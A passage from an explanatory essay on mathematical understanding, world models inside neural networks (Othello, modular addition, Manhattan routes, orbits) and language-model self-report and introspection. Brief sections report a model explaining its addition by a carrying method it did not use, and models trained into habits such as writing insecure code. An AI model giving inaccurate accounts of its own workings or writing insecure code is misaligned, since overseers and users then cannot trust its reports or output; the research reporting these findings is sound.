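Gupta and Pruthi use three of these abilities to argue against world models. They say a model that tracks only the steps of Zagier's proof can't outline it, pick out the key step or explain why anyone would consider those triples. Hamami and Morris's sorting is mostly convincing, but counting generalizing as a kind of checking is odd, because a reader could check every line of Euclid's proof without ever suspecting that multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1 would prove something new.

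In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026), an ability theorist, argues that a theory of mathematical understanding only has to describe abilities like these, and can ignore whether a brain, a program or a whole community of mathematicians has them. But he thinks a good account of an ability will describe representations and the processes that work on them, as well as outward behaviour. This brings him close to the view that understanding requires a model and the capacity to reason from it.

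### Proofs that arrive before the understanding

Mathematicians have worried about the gap between proof and understanding at least since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Avigad quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the controversy over their proof arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. Thurston compared these people to beginners with computers, who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't really want the list.

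AI has made the gap much more common. It now produces proofs of famous problems, and proof assistants, programs such as Lean and Isabelle that check each step of a formal proof, can confirm that they are correct. *Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that this formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable to people who want knowledge.

A striking example came in July 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with the AI system Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it in Isabelle. The conjecture is about maps that take several numbers and return the same number of others, using only addition and multiplication. It held that if a map of this kind is reversible close to every point, then it is reversible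 everywhere. The counterexample takes three numbers and is reversible close to every point, but it sends three different points to the same place:

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0)

Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the last of the three outputs is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which equals 2 + 4½ − 6½ = 0 at the second point.

The mathematician Terence Tao explained the counterexample the next day in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. He notes that it can be checked extremely quickly but looks like a massive miracle. For the map to be reversible near every point, around 1,300 terms in a certain polynomial must cancel, but each of the map's three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Even a long brute-force search would probably not have found the counterexample.

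Tao's digestion starts with ordinary multiplication of algebraic expressions. A linear expression times a quadratic one gives a cubic, and most cubics come from three such products, because any of their three linear factors can be the one that stands alone. In Tao's coordinates, the place where the three points meet is the cubic

s²t − t³/4 = t × (s − t/2) × (s + t/2)

and each of the three points corresponds to setting one of these factors apart from the other two. So there is nothing mysterious about there being three of them. It is also clear why the map is reversible over short distances. If someone changes the linear and quadratic expressions only slightly, the root of the linear one stays close to where it was, so the product still shows which of the three roots belongs to it. This works as long as the linear expression shares no root with the quadratic, and Tao adds an equation that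 guarantees it.

The remaining problem is to turn this multiplication into a map on three numbers. A linear and a quadratic expression have five coefficients in total, and imposing two equations on them leaves a three-dimensional space. That space must also be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, so that three freely chosen numbers can label every point in it. There are essentially three ways to choose the second equation, and only one works. Tao proves by calculation that it works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

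Tao can therefore outline the counterexample, identify its key ideas and explain why most of its steps are natural, but one important step still looks like luck. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different approach and explains which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but not their coefficients.

None of this settles whether Claude Fable had a plan like Tao's when it found the map. According to Hamami and Morris, readers can understand a proof by constructing a rational plan that would have led to it, even if its author had none. They give the example that group theory let later mathematicians understand the strategies in some of Euler's and Gauss's proofs better than Euler and Gauss did.

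### Explaining it on camera

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a 20 to 30 minute video with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the reason is that AI has made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. The committee expects that many such authors could not explain their results well or answer basic questions about them, which would defeat one of the purposes of holding a conference.

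The authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to give the talk in person. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should cover the problem and its context, the key ideas and intuition behind the proofs, and the main difficulties and how the authors overcame them. This comes close to the abilities Avigad describes, such as giving an outline, picking out the key steps and explaining why they are natural. The committee lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

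A recorded talk is a fairly weak test, however, because an author could memorize a script written by an AI. Some of the other abilities Avigad describes would be much harder to fake in front of a live audience. Someone could ask the speaker where the proof would fail without one of its assumptions, or whether it would still work for a slightly different problem.

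## Do neural networks contain models of what they predict?

An audience can only ask questions to find out whether a speaker understands a proof, but researchers studying a neural network can also look inside it. They can record every number it computes, change some of them, and run it again. This lets them check whether a network that predicts well contains an internal model, and whether its predictions depend on that model.

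### Reading a network and changing it

While a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, known as its activity. Researchers train probes to read facts off this list. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total is above zero. For example, a layer might have only two numbers, x and y, and a probe for "it is raining in this story" might compute

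score = 2x − y − 4

If the activity is (3, 1), the score is 1 and the probe outputs yes. If the activity is (1, 1), the score is −3 and the probe outputs no. Researchers set the weights using stories where they know the answer, then test the probe on new stories.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. If a network predicts delivery times from order forms that include the customer's name, a probe might identify the first letter of the name from the network's activity every time, even if that letter had no effect on the predicted time. A probe can also detect something other than what it was meant to detect. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a probe meant to recognize texts about politicians may respond to texts about people in general, unless the contrasting examples include texts about people who aren't politicians.

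To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activity from (3, 1) to (1, 1), so that the probe's output becomes "no rain", and let the later layers continue from there. If the network stops predicting umbrellas, its output depended on the information the probe detected. If the prediction doesn't change, the network probably wasn't using that information.

Beckmann and Queloz retell an analogy that illustrates the difference. A crow outside a window hears two friends calling out their moves in a board game and starts calling out legal moves itself. The friends then find that seeds on its perch are arranged like the pieces on their board. The match could be a coincidence, but if they rearrange the seeds and the crow then calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it must be using the seeds.

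### A network trained on Othello moves

The game in the analogy is Othello, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues used for a well-known experiment in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

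Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network to continue lists of Othello moves. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. Each move was represented by one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are full from the start. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

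The network might have memorized its training games. To test this, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. That network's top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows how often the probes were wrong, using the layer that gave the best result in each case. (A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.)

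| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that because the nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, it may have computed the board itself rather than found it in the network being studied. The same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, which partly answers this worry.

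Interventions gave a better answer. In each of 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues picked a square and altered the network's activity until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They then compared the legal moves in the altered position with the same number of the network's top choices, counting one error for each illegal move among those choices and one for each legal move missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when they left the activity alone. They also tried 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have memorized what to do in them. The average there was 0.06 errors, against 2.59.

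Changing the model at one layer was often not enough. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at the fifth layer and the next layer changed it back, presumably because it could still draw on information about the original moves. The method worked best when they repeated the change over five layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the layers to scratch paper on which the network builds and uses its model at the same time. A researcher can read the model at one layer but may therefore have to change it at several layers to control it.

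### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify each disc as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for black and white.

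A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black exactly when m and t are equal, which is when m × t = +1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and t, and no weighted sum is positive whenever they are equal and negative whenever they differ. A nonlinear probe can multiply them, so Li and colleagues' probe may have done that step itself. But working out who owns each disc is much harder, and the network had already done that.

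The simpler description also made interventions easier. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position on average, about as few as the original method. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02.

But the network's internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes finds all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can first read the whole board correctly. This happens more often as the game goes on, perhaps because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Even so, changing the internal board in 1,000 late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with only 0.112 errors on average. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that networks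 may switch between modelling the world and using shortcuts, but this network more likely does both at once.

### What later Othello experiments added

Other researchers have since repeated and extended these experiments. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using a method that doesn't need labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

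In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on ordinary Othello mixed with a variant. In one variant, a player can place a disc next to any of her own, and trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The network represented both games' boards in much the same way. A probe for ordinary Othello worked nearly as well as the variant's own probe for altering the network's representation of the variant's board.

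In another experiment the two games had identical rules, but one used scrambled symbols for the squares. At first the two sets of probes looked unrelated. After the researchers rotated one set, the similarity was 0.98 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.68 for shuffled probes. This is good evidence that the network had learned a representation of the board whose structure doesn't depend on the symbols in its input.

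A player also has to update the board after every move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how the network first updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves. The updating seems to depend partly on many narrow rules. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2024 analysis by Lin and colleagues, who found one rule that changes particular squares only when a player has played A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how far the game has progressed and favour edge squares near the end. A person who learns how to trap discs can apply the same rule anywhere on the board. The network has a good model of the position, but the way it updates that model looks more like a long list of special cases.

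*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by the 58th move of a game. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' figure of 0.01%, which counts only the network's top choice. Probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves, and also different kinds of illegal move, such as playing on an occupied square and playing out of turn. But Cao and colleagues left interventions to future work, so it isn't known whether the network uses this information.

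The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the original Othello experiment as evidence that language models build world models. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network uses a representation of the board to make its predictions, but argues that the interventions don't show that the trained network could discover new rules, and that calling the representation a world model doesn't show this either.

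### Adding on a circle

In another 2023 study, which Beckmann and Queloz describe, Neel Nanda and a different group of colleagues observed a network replacing memorized answers with a general method. They trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers held some back for testing.

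The network soon answered all its training questions correctly but did badly on questions it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its score on the unseen ones rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". Freeborn trained a similar network on 60% of the questions and saw the same delay.

Inside the network, the researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle. Clocks work the same way with 12 in place of 113, so that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes an angle A of 270° and 5 becomes an angle B of 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles using a pair of school identities:

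cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 270° the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 150° they are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities therefore give

cos(A + B) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle of the hour hand at two o'clock. The network never has to subtract 12, because 420° and 60° are the same point on the circle.

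It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and A + B. The right answer scores 1, but with 113 numbers on the circle, neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart, so the answers on either side of the right one score 0.998. To widen this gap, the network uses five circles with different spacing and adds up the scores. The next table shows this on the clock, with a second circle on which each hour is 150° instead of 30°.

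| Answer to 9 + 5 | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 11 or 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The best wrong answers score 87% as much as the right answer on the first circle alone, and half as much with both circles. Each column is a wave that rises and falls around the clock, and the waves reinforce each other most at the right answer.

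This is an internal model in a strict sense, since points on the circles correspond to numbers and rotation corresponds to addition. It is also narrow, because the network divides its circles into 113 steps, which would not help it find remainders after dividing by 114.

The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different stages of training, to test it with only the circles and with everything except the circles. In the first phase, the network memorized. In the second, it formed the circles while the memorized answers were still there. The score on new questions jumped only in the third phase, when training removed the memorized answers. So for a while the network contained a general method that someone who saw only its answers would have missed.

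The improvement depended on weight decay, a penalty for large weights that training adds to the penalty for wrong answers. This added penalty favours one compact method over thousands of stored answers. Freeborn reports that without it, the network memorizes indefinitely.

### Streets that do not exist

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network's answers were consistent with each other. They trained the network on taxi routes in Manhattan and asked it for directions between pairs of places. According to Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, the directions were accurate 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers built from its answers included roads that don't exist, some of which crossed Central Park or ran diagonally across the street grid.

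Two drivers who reach the same corner by different routes have the same streets ahead of them. A network with a single map of the city should therefore allow both to continue in the same ways. Vafa said this network gave him one map when he turned right and a completely different one when he turned left.

The network can probably score 99% with such a bad map because routes use some streets much more often than others. A mistake about a rarely used turn barely raises the training loss and seldom shows up in a test on similar routes, but it still puts a false street on the map. The theorem on general agents would also lead us to expect this, since a system competent only at a narrow range of goals may need an accurate model of only part of its environment.

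Vafa's team compared Othello networks in the same way, according to a summary by Cao and colleagues. A network trained on championship games would predict a move after one list of earlier moves but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. A network trained on random games didn't have these problems.

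Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can choose legal moves nearly perfectly, and probes can read the board from it nearly perfectly, while it is probably memorizing patterns in its training games. "Nearly perfectly" overstates both results, at least for the championship network that Li and colleagues tested. Its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even their best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong.

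The two networks probably differ because of their training games, since Li and colleagues used the same design for both. They trained one on about 140,000 championship games and the other on 20 million random ones. Experts also avoid most legal moves, so the championship games contain very few examples of what happens after a bad move. The comparison doesn't show whether the number of games or their variety mattered more.

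### Predicting orbits without a law of force

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in physics. They trained a network on the orbits of planets until it predicted their positions well, then retrained it to predict the forces on them. This should have been easy if the network had already been using Newton's law of gravitation, but the forces it predicted did not follow that law.

A circular orbit shows how a system could predict positions without knowing anything about forces. If a planet moves through an angle θ between one observation and the next, its position follows exactly from the previous two:

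next position = 2 cos θ × current position − previous position

If θ is 10°, then 2 cos θ is 1.970. Starting from the points (1, 0) and (0.985, 0.174), the rule gives (0.940, 0.342), which is where the planet will be. The rule needs only one number for each orbit, which earlier positions reveal, and it includes neither mass nor force. (This is an illustration, not something the researchers found inside the network.)

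The result suggests that whatever the network had learned about positions was hard to reuse for a closely related question. The network could still have had a model of the orbits without a law of force, as Kepler did when he used ellipses to calculate where planets would be.

Freeborn's own experiment with Mars shows how much the form of the answer matters. He trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's observations. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time, and the other had to derive its predictions from an elliptical orbit. The second system arrived at an orbital period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (how far an orbit departs from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern values of 687 days and 0.093. The first system also matched the observations, but an astronomer couldn't get an eccentricity from it without adding a model of the orbit. Freeborn concedes that the elliptical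 version had some of Kepler's insight built in.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

A network can also generalize fairly well by using many rules of thumb instead of a single method. In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues examined how language models do ordinary arithmetic. Freeborn reports that the models relied on a large "bag of heuristics" rather than on memorized answers or the general rules of arithmetic.

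Beckmann and Queloz give an example from Claude 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. When the model adds 36 and 59, one part estimates that the answer is about 92. Another part calculates that it ends in 5, and another that its last two digits are 95. None of these parts does the whole sum, but together they favour 95.

A child who adds in columns also works out the last digit separately, but the child can repeat the same steps for numbers of any length. Rules of thumb that each cover a limited range stop working once the numbers are large enough. Freeborn notes that language models made more mistakes as the numbers got larger. He adds that Nikankin and colleagues studied only numbers small enough for the models to read as a single symbol, so their results don't show how the models handled longer ones.

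Rules of thumb can still reflect real facts about the target. For example, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5, so Freeborn describes models that do arithmetic with such rules as having a partial understanding of it. BERT's shortcut with the word "not", by contrast, worked only because of how someone had written the test.

### Concepts, states and principles

Beckmann and Queloz argue that these findings show real understanding at three levels. They start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how things are connected.

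The lowest level, conceptual understanding, connects different appearances of the same thing. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. It reaches its highest values only when the bridge is the subject, so it is more specific than a pattern for bridges or famous landmarks. When the researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

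State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. A network can store facts that stay the same, such as where the bridge is, in its weights. Other facts change, and the Othello network tracks these by updating its model of the board as new moves come in. Principled understanding is the highest level, where a single rule replaces many separate facts, as in the network that learned to add on circles.

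The levels are useful because they direct attention to what a particular network does with a particular task. But Beckmann and Queloz go too far in saying that the addition network meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding. They cite Alison Hills, among other philosophers, for the inferential abilities that go with grasping an explanation. The network can answer new questions, but it cannot follow explanations or give them in its own words, which Hills also requires.

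Beckmann and Queloz caution that large language models contain a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms that run at the same time, so a good one doesn't always determine the answer. For example, researchers have found a mechanism that follows the logical form of an argument and others that respond to whether its content is plausible. A model may therefore accept a valid argument that all apples are fruits but reject an equally valid one that some apples are institutions.

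In 2025, Merullo and colleagues separated a model's weights into those that matter for many inputs and those that matter for only a few. Removing the second group made the model worse at reciting its training text and at answering factual questions from memory, but left its logical reasoning mostly intact. Memorized material and more general skills therefore seem to be at least partly separate inside the model.

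### Fractured understanding

Freeborn is more skeptical about the highest level. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis holds that neural networks often do understand things, but usually in pieces that don't fit together into a few general principles. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if its claims are so separate that evidence for one doesn't support the others. While the addition network was still memorizing, learning that 55 + 71 gives 13 didn't help it with 56 + 71. Once it had the circles, it computed both answers by the same method.

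Freeborn gives three reasons to expect fragments. A large network can store many separate rules. Training improves a network in small steps, so it tends to find a rule that works for some cases before one that works for all. Once a patchwork of rules gives good enough answers, training puts little pressure on the network to replace it. The addition network did replace its memorized answers, but weight decay added pressure to do so, and the task had a simple underlying rule.

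A simple failure that Freeborn takes from the psychologist Gary Marcus shows what a fragment can look like. Marcus trained a network on even numbers only, to return whatever number it received. It worked for other even numbers near those it had trained on but gave nonsense for odd ones.

Some of Freeborn's other examples are less convincing. He counts the Othello network as a mild case of internal variables not matching the natural ones, because it records "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. But the rules of Othello are the same for both players, so "mine" and "yours" are arguably the more natural variables. Freeborn acknowledges that they suit the task better than black and white, the researchers' first choice.

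Freeborn mostly agrees with Beckmann and Queloz on the facts. All three accept that networks contain real structure alongside shortcuts, and that people rely on rules of thumb too. Freeborn thinks much human understanding is just as piecemeal, but Beckmann and Queloz think people also have a distinctive ability to override their shortcuts and look for simpler principles. They argue that the mixture in language models makes them harder to trust, because even a very good record doesn't show whether a model reached its answers by a general principle or by many separate shortcuts.

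### From small networks to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks that learned one task. Even in November 2026, Cao and colleagues were studying an Othello network with about 25 million weights, trained only on lists of moves. The Claude examples come from much larger models that can do many things, but they date from 2024. None of these studies settles what the frontier models of late 2026 contain.

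Larger systems may contain both more general models and more fragments. Frontier models learn from far more varied material than championship Othello games or taxi routes, so rules that work only in familiar cases are less likely to be enough. But they also have much more capacity to store such rules, and Beckmann and Queloz point out that training does little to limit how many mechanisms a language model develops.

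Frontier models are also harder to test. Othello has 64 squares with three possible states each, and anyone can work out the correct board from a list of moves. Researchers used those correct boards to train their probes and to predict what each intervention should do. When a frontier model gives medical advice, nobody has a complete record of the patient's condition to compare with the model's activity. Researchers can still probe for single facts, such as whether the patient has a fever, and change them to see whether the advice changes. But to find out whether the model's representation of the patient is coherent, they would need to know which facts should change together.

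## Can a neural network state and use the model it has learned?

A network trained only on Othello moves can output only moves, so it can't describe how it keeps track of the board. A language model can do a task and also describe how it did it, and researchers can compare that description with what they find inside the network.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku in a study published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They traced how the model adds 36 and 59 and found that it combines a rough estimate with a separately calculated last digit. The table shows the steps of each route.

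| Approximate route | Last-digit route |
|---|---|
| One number is near 57 | One number ends in 9 |
| A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within five of the true sum to pick out 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). When the researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same two routes.

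The reply describes a correct way to add, but not the way the model added. Lindsey and colleagues think the two differ because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through adjustments to its weights that reduced errors.

People make similar mistakes. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, so they explain their actions from the context and from general beliefs about how people decide. Piaget's children did this when they said they had let go of the ball in front of the box. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a person can correctly report what she considered and still be wrong about how it affected her choice. Claude's reply is a bit like that, because the model did combine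 the 6 with the 9, but the researchers found no sign that it carried the 1.

The model can also use arithmetic that it describes incorrectly. Lindsey and colleagues found that it used the pattern for "6 plus 9" in a list of academic references, where it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the pattern with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. So one piece of arithmetic serves many purposes, as a stored word does in Evans's language.

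The model's explanations are sometimes right. In another test, it read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver results, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers found that it had represented preeclampsia internally before writing the word. When they suppressed that representation, it asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. So the reason the model gave was one of the causes of its choice, though this was a single textbook case.

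### Naming a hidden function

Players of the sugar-factory game saw inputs and outputs for 40 turns or more and usually couldn't state the rule. Treutlein and colleagues gave language models a similar problem in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names such as "rkadzu". Each basic training example gave one input and its output, such as 19 and 6 for a function that divides by three and rounds down, and no example gave a definition.

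Afterwards the researchers asked what each function computed, without showing the model any examples. The model could define most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, but struggled with those that both multiply and add. It could also run functions backwards, for example working out that x is 22 if x + 14 is 36, although it had only practised going from x to the result. EQUATION, the program for falling balls, can't do this with its own formula. The model had probably seen x + 14 many times before this training, so the researchers also tried rarer functions such as x + 883, and it did well on those too.

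The same study included four other tasks.

| Hidden fact | What the model trained on | How well GPT-3.5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Which city "City 50337" is | Its distance and direction from cities at least 2,000 km away | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| How biased a coin is | Results of single flips | Low accuracy, but researchers could tell 22 of 24 models trained on a 70% or an 80% coin apart by their answers |
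| Which two functions produced the data | Outputs of both, with no names | Poor, but better than its baseline |
| Whether each of several variables is 0 or 1 | Whether sums of the variables were odd or even | Gave the right value 80% probability on average |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four of these. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than when it was trained on them. The researchers conclude that the models probably worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling examples when questioned.

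In the city task, the models' average error was 283 kilometres for distances to faraway cities, but they did worse on cities less than 2,000 kilometres away. A person who had worked out that City 50337 was Paris would know that it was close to Brussels. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble giving distances unlike those they had trained on. If so, a model could name the city but fail to use that knowledge to correct its distances.

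A model's definition of a function also doesn't show how the model computes it. GPT-3.5 might define a function as "x + 14" and still produce the outputs by rules of thumb, as Claude did with 36 + 59. The definition is still a fact about the target, which is what matters for an explicit model of the target, whether or not GPT-3.5 can also describe its own workings.

### Describing a trained habit

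In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to have certain habits, such as taking risks, but didn't train them to talk about those habits. The models could often describe them anyway. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these setups in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. One model learned to prefer gambles to guaranteed rewards, and another learned to write insecure code. Others learned to steer the other person in a conversation into saying a secret word, either "ring" or "spring".

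The researchers then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The table gives the share of answers that described the habit. For the last column, the researchers kept the model's original weights and only added a fixed list of numbers to its activity.

| Habit | Training all layers | Small change to one layer | Adding a fixed list of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
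| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Eliciting "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Eliciting "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The last column suggests that the added numbers may simply make everything to do with risk more prominent, so that the model both chooses gambles and answers "risk" when asked what it prefers. The habit and the description would then have the same cause, and the model would not have examined its habit to produce the description. The researchers also did not find a general ability to report on habits. The numbers for risk and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and adding the numbers for one habit rarely made a model describe the other.

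Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used a harder test, with preferences that nobody could guess. They trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with random weights for five attributes. One character, Gregor Samsa, was buying a washing machine, with attributes such as noise and price. Suppose his weights are −3 for noise and −1 for price, and each attribute is measured from 0 to 1. A quiet, expensive machine with noise 0.2 and price 0.9 scores −0.6 − 0.9 = −1.5. A loud, cheap one with noise 0.7 and price 0.1 scores −2.1 − 0.1 = −2.2, so Samsa takes the quiet one. The training data contained only choices like this. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models for the weights.

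| Correlation, largest model | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Between its choices and the true preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Between its reported weights and its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model therefore learned to choose well long before it could report the weights behind its choices, and it learned to report them without being trained to. This resembles Karmiloff-Smith's account, in which knowledge in a system later becomes available to that system. But smaller models of the same family chose about as well and never learned to report the weights, so mastering a task doesn't seem to be enough for this ability to develop. A large model from another family showed no delay between choosing well and reporting the weights.

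Atkinson and colleagues also found a likely reason for the change. During training, the knowledge of preferences moved five or six layers earlier, perhaps to where the parts that produce words could use it. To test this, they took a 40-layer model that could not report its preferences and trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, which forced it to store the preferences early. Its reports became much better. This is good evidence because the researchers changed where the knowledge was stored and the reports changed with it.

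They then compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting depended on more of the same parts of the network. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. An examiner might therefore be able to spot unreliable reports without knowing the correct ones.

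### Does this count as introspection?

Several experiments suggest that language models have information about themselves that an outsider lacks. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when the behaviour of models trained to explain themselves changed, their explanations changed to match, even though the explanations they were trained on stayed the same. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly they pick words, no better than they predict that of other models.

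*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, and the model must represent those states as its own instead of merely using them. The paper compares such a model to a computer program that can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory, whereas an ordinary program only calculates with them.

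Singh and colleagues applied these conditions to two earlier experiments. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well from the input text alone, so the task didn't require any knowledge of that activity. In the other, Claude models could sometimes detect that researchers had added a concept to their activity. Singh and colleagues couldn't test those models, so they ran a version of the experiment on four open models and included trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering in those trials too, apparently detecting something unusual without identifying what it was.

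These are fair criticisms of claims about introspection, but an explicit model of a target doesn't require introspection. A student who writes down the formula for falling bodies describes falling bodies without observing her own brain. Atkinson and colleagues' result can be read the same way. The preferences are Gregor Samsa's, so a model that reports them accurately has stated what it learned about him, even if it can't observe its own workings.

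### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Models can also fail in the opposite direction, by stating something correctly but failing to use it. In one example, GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognized that it didn't.

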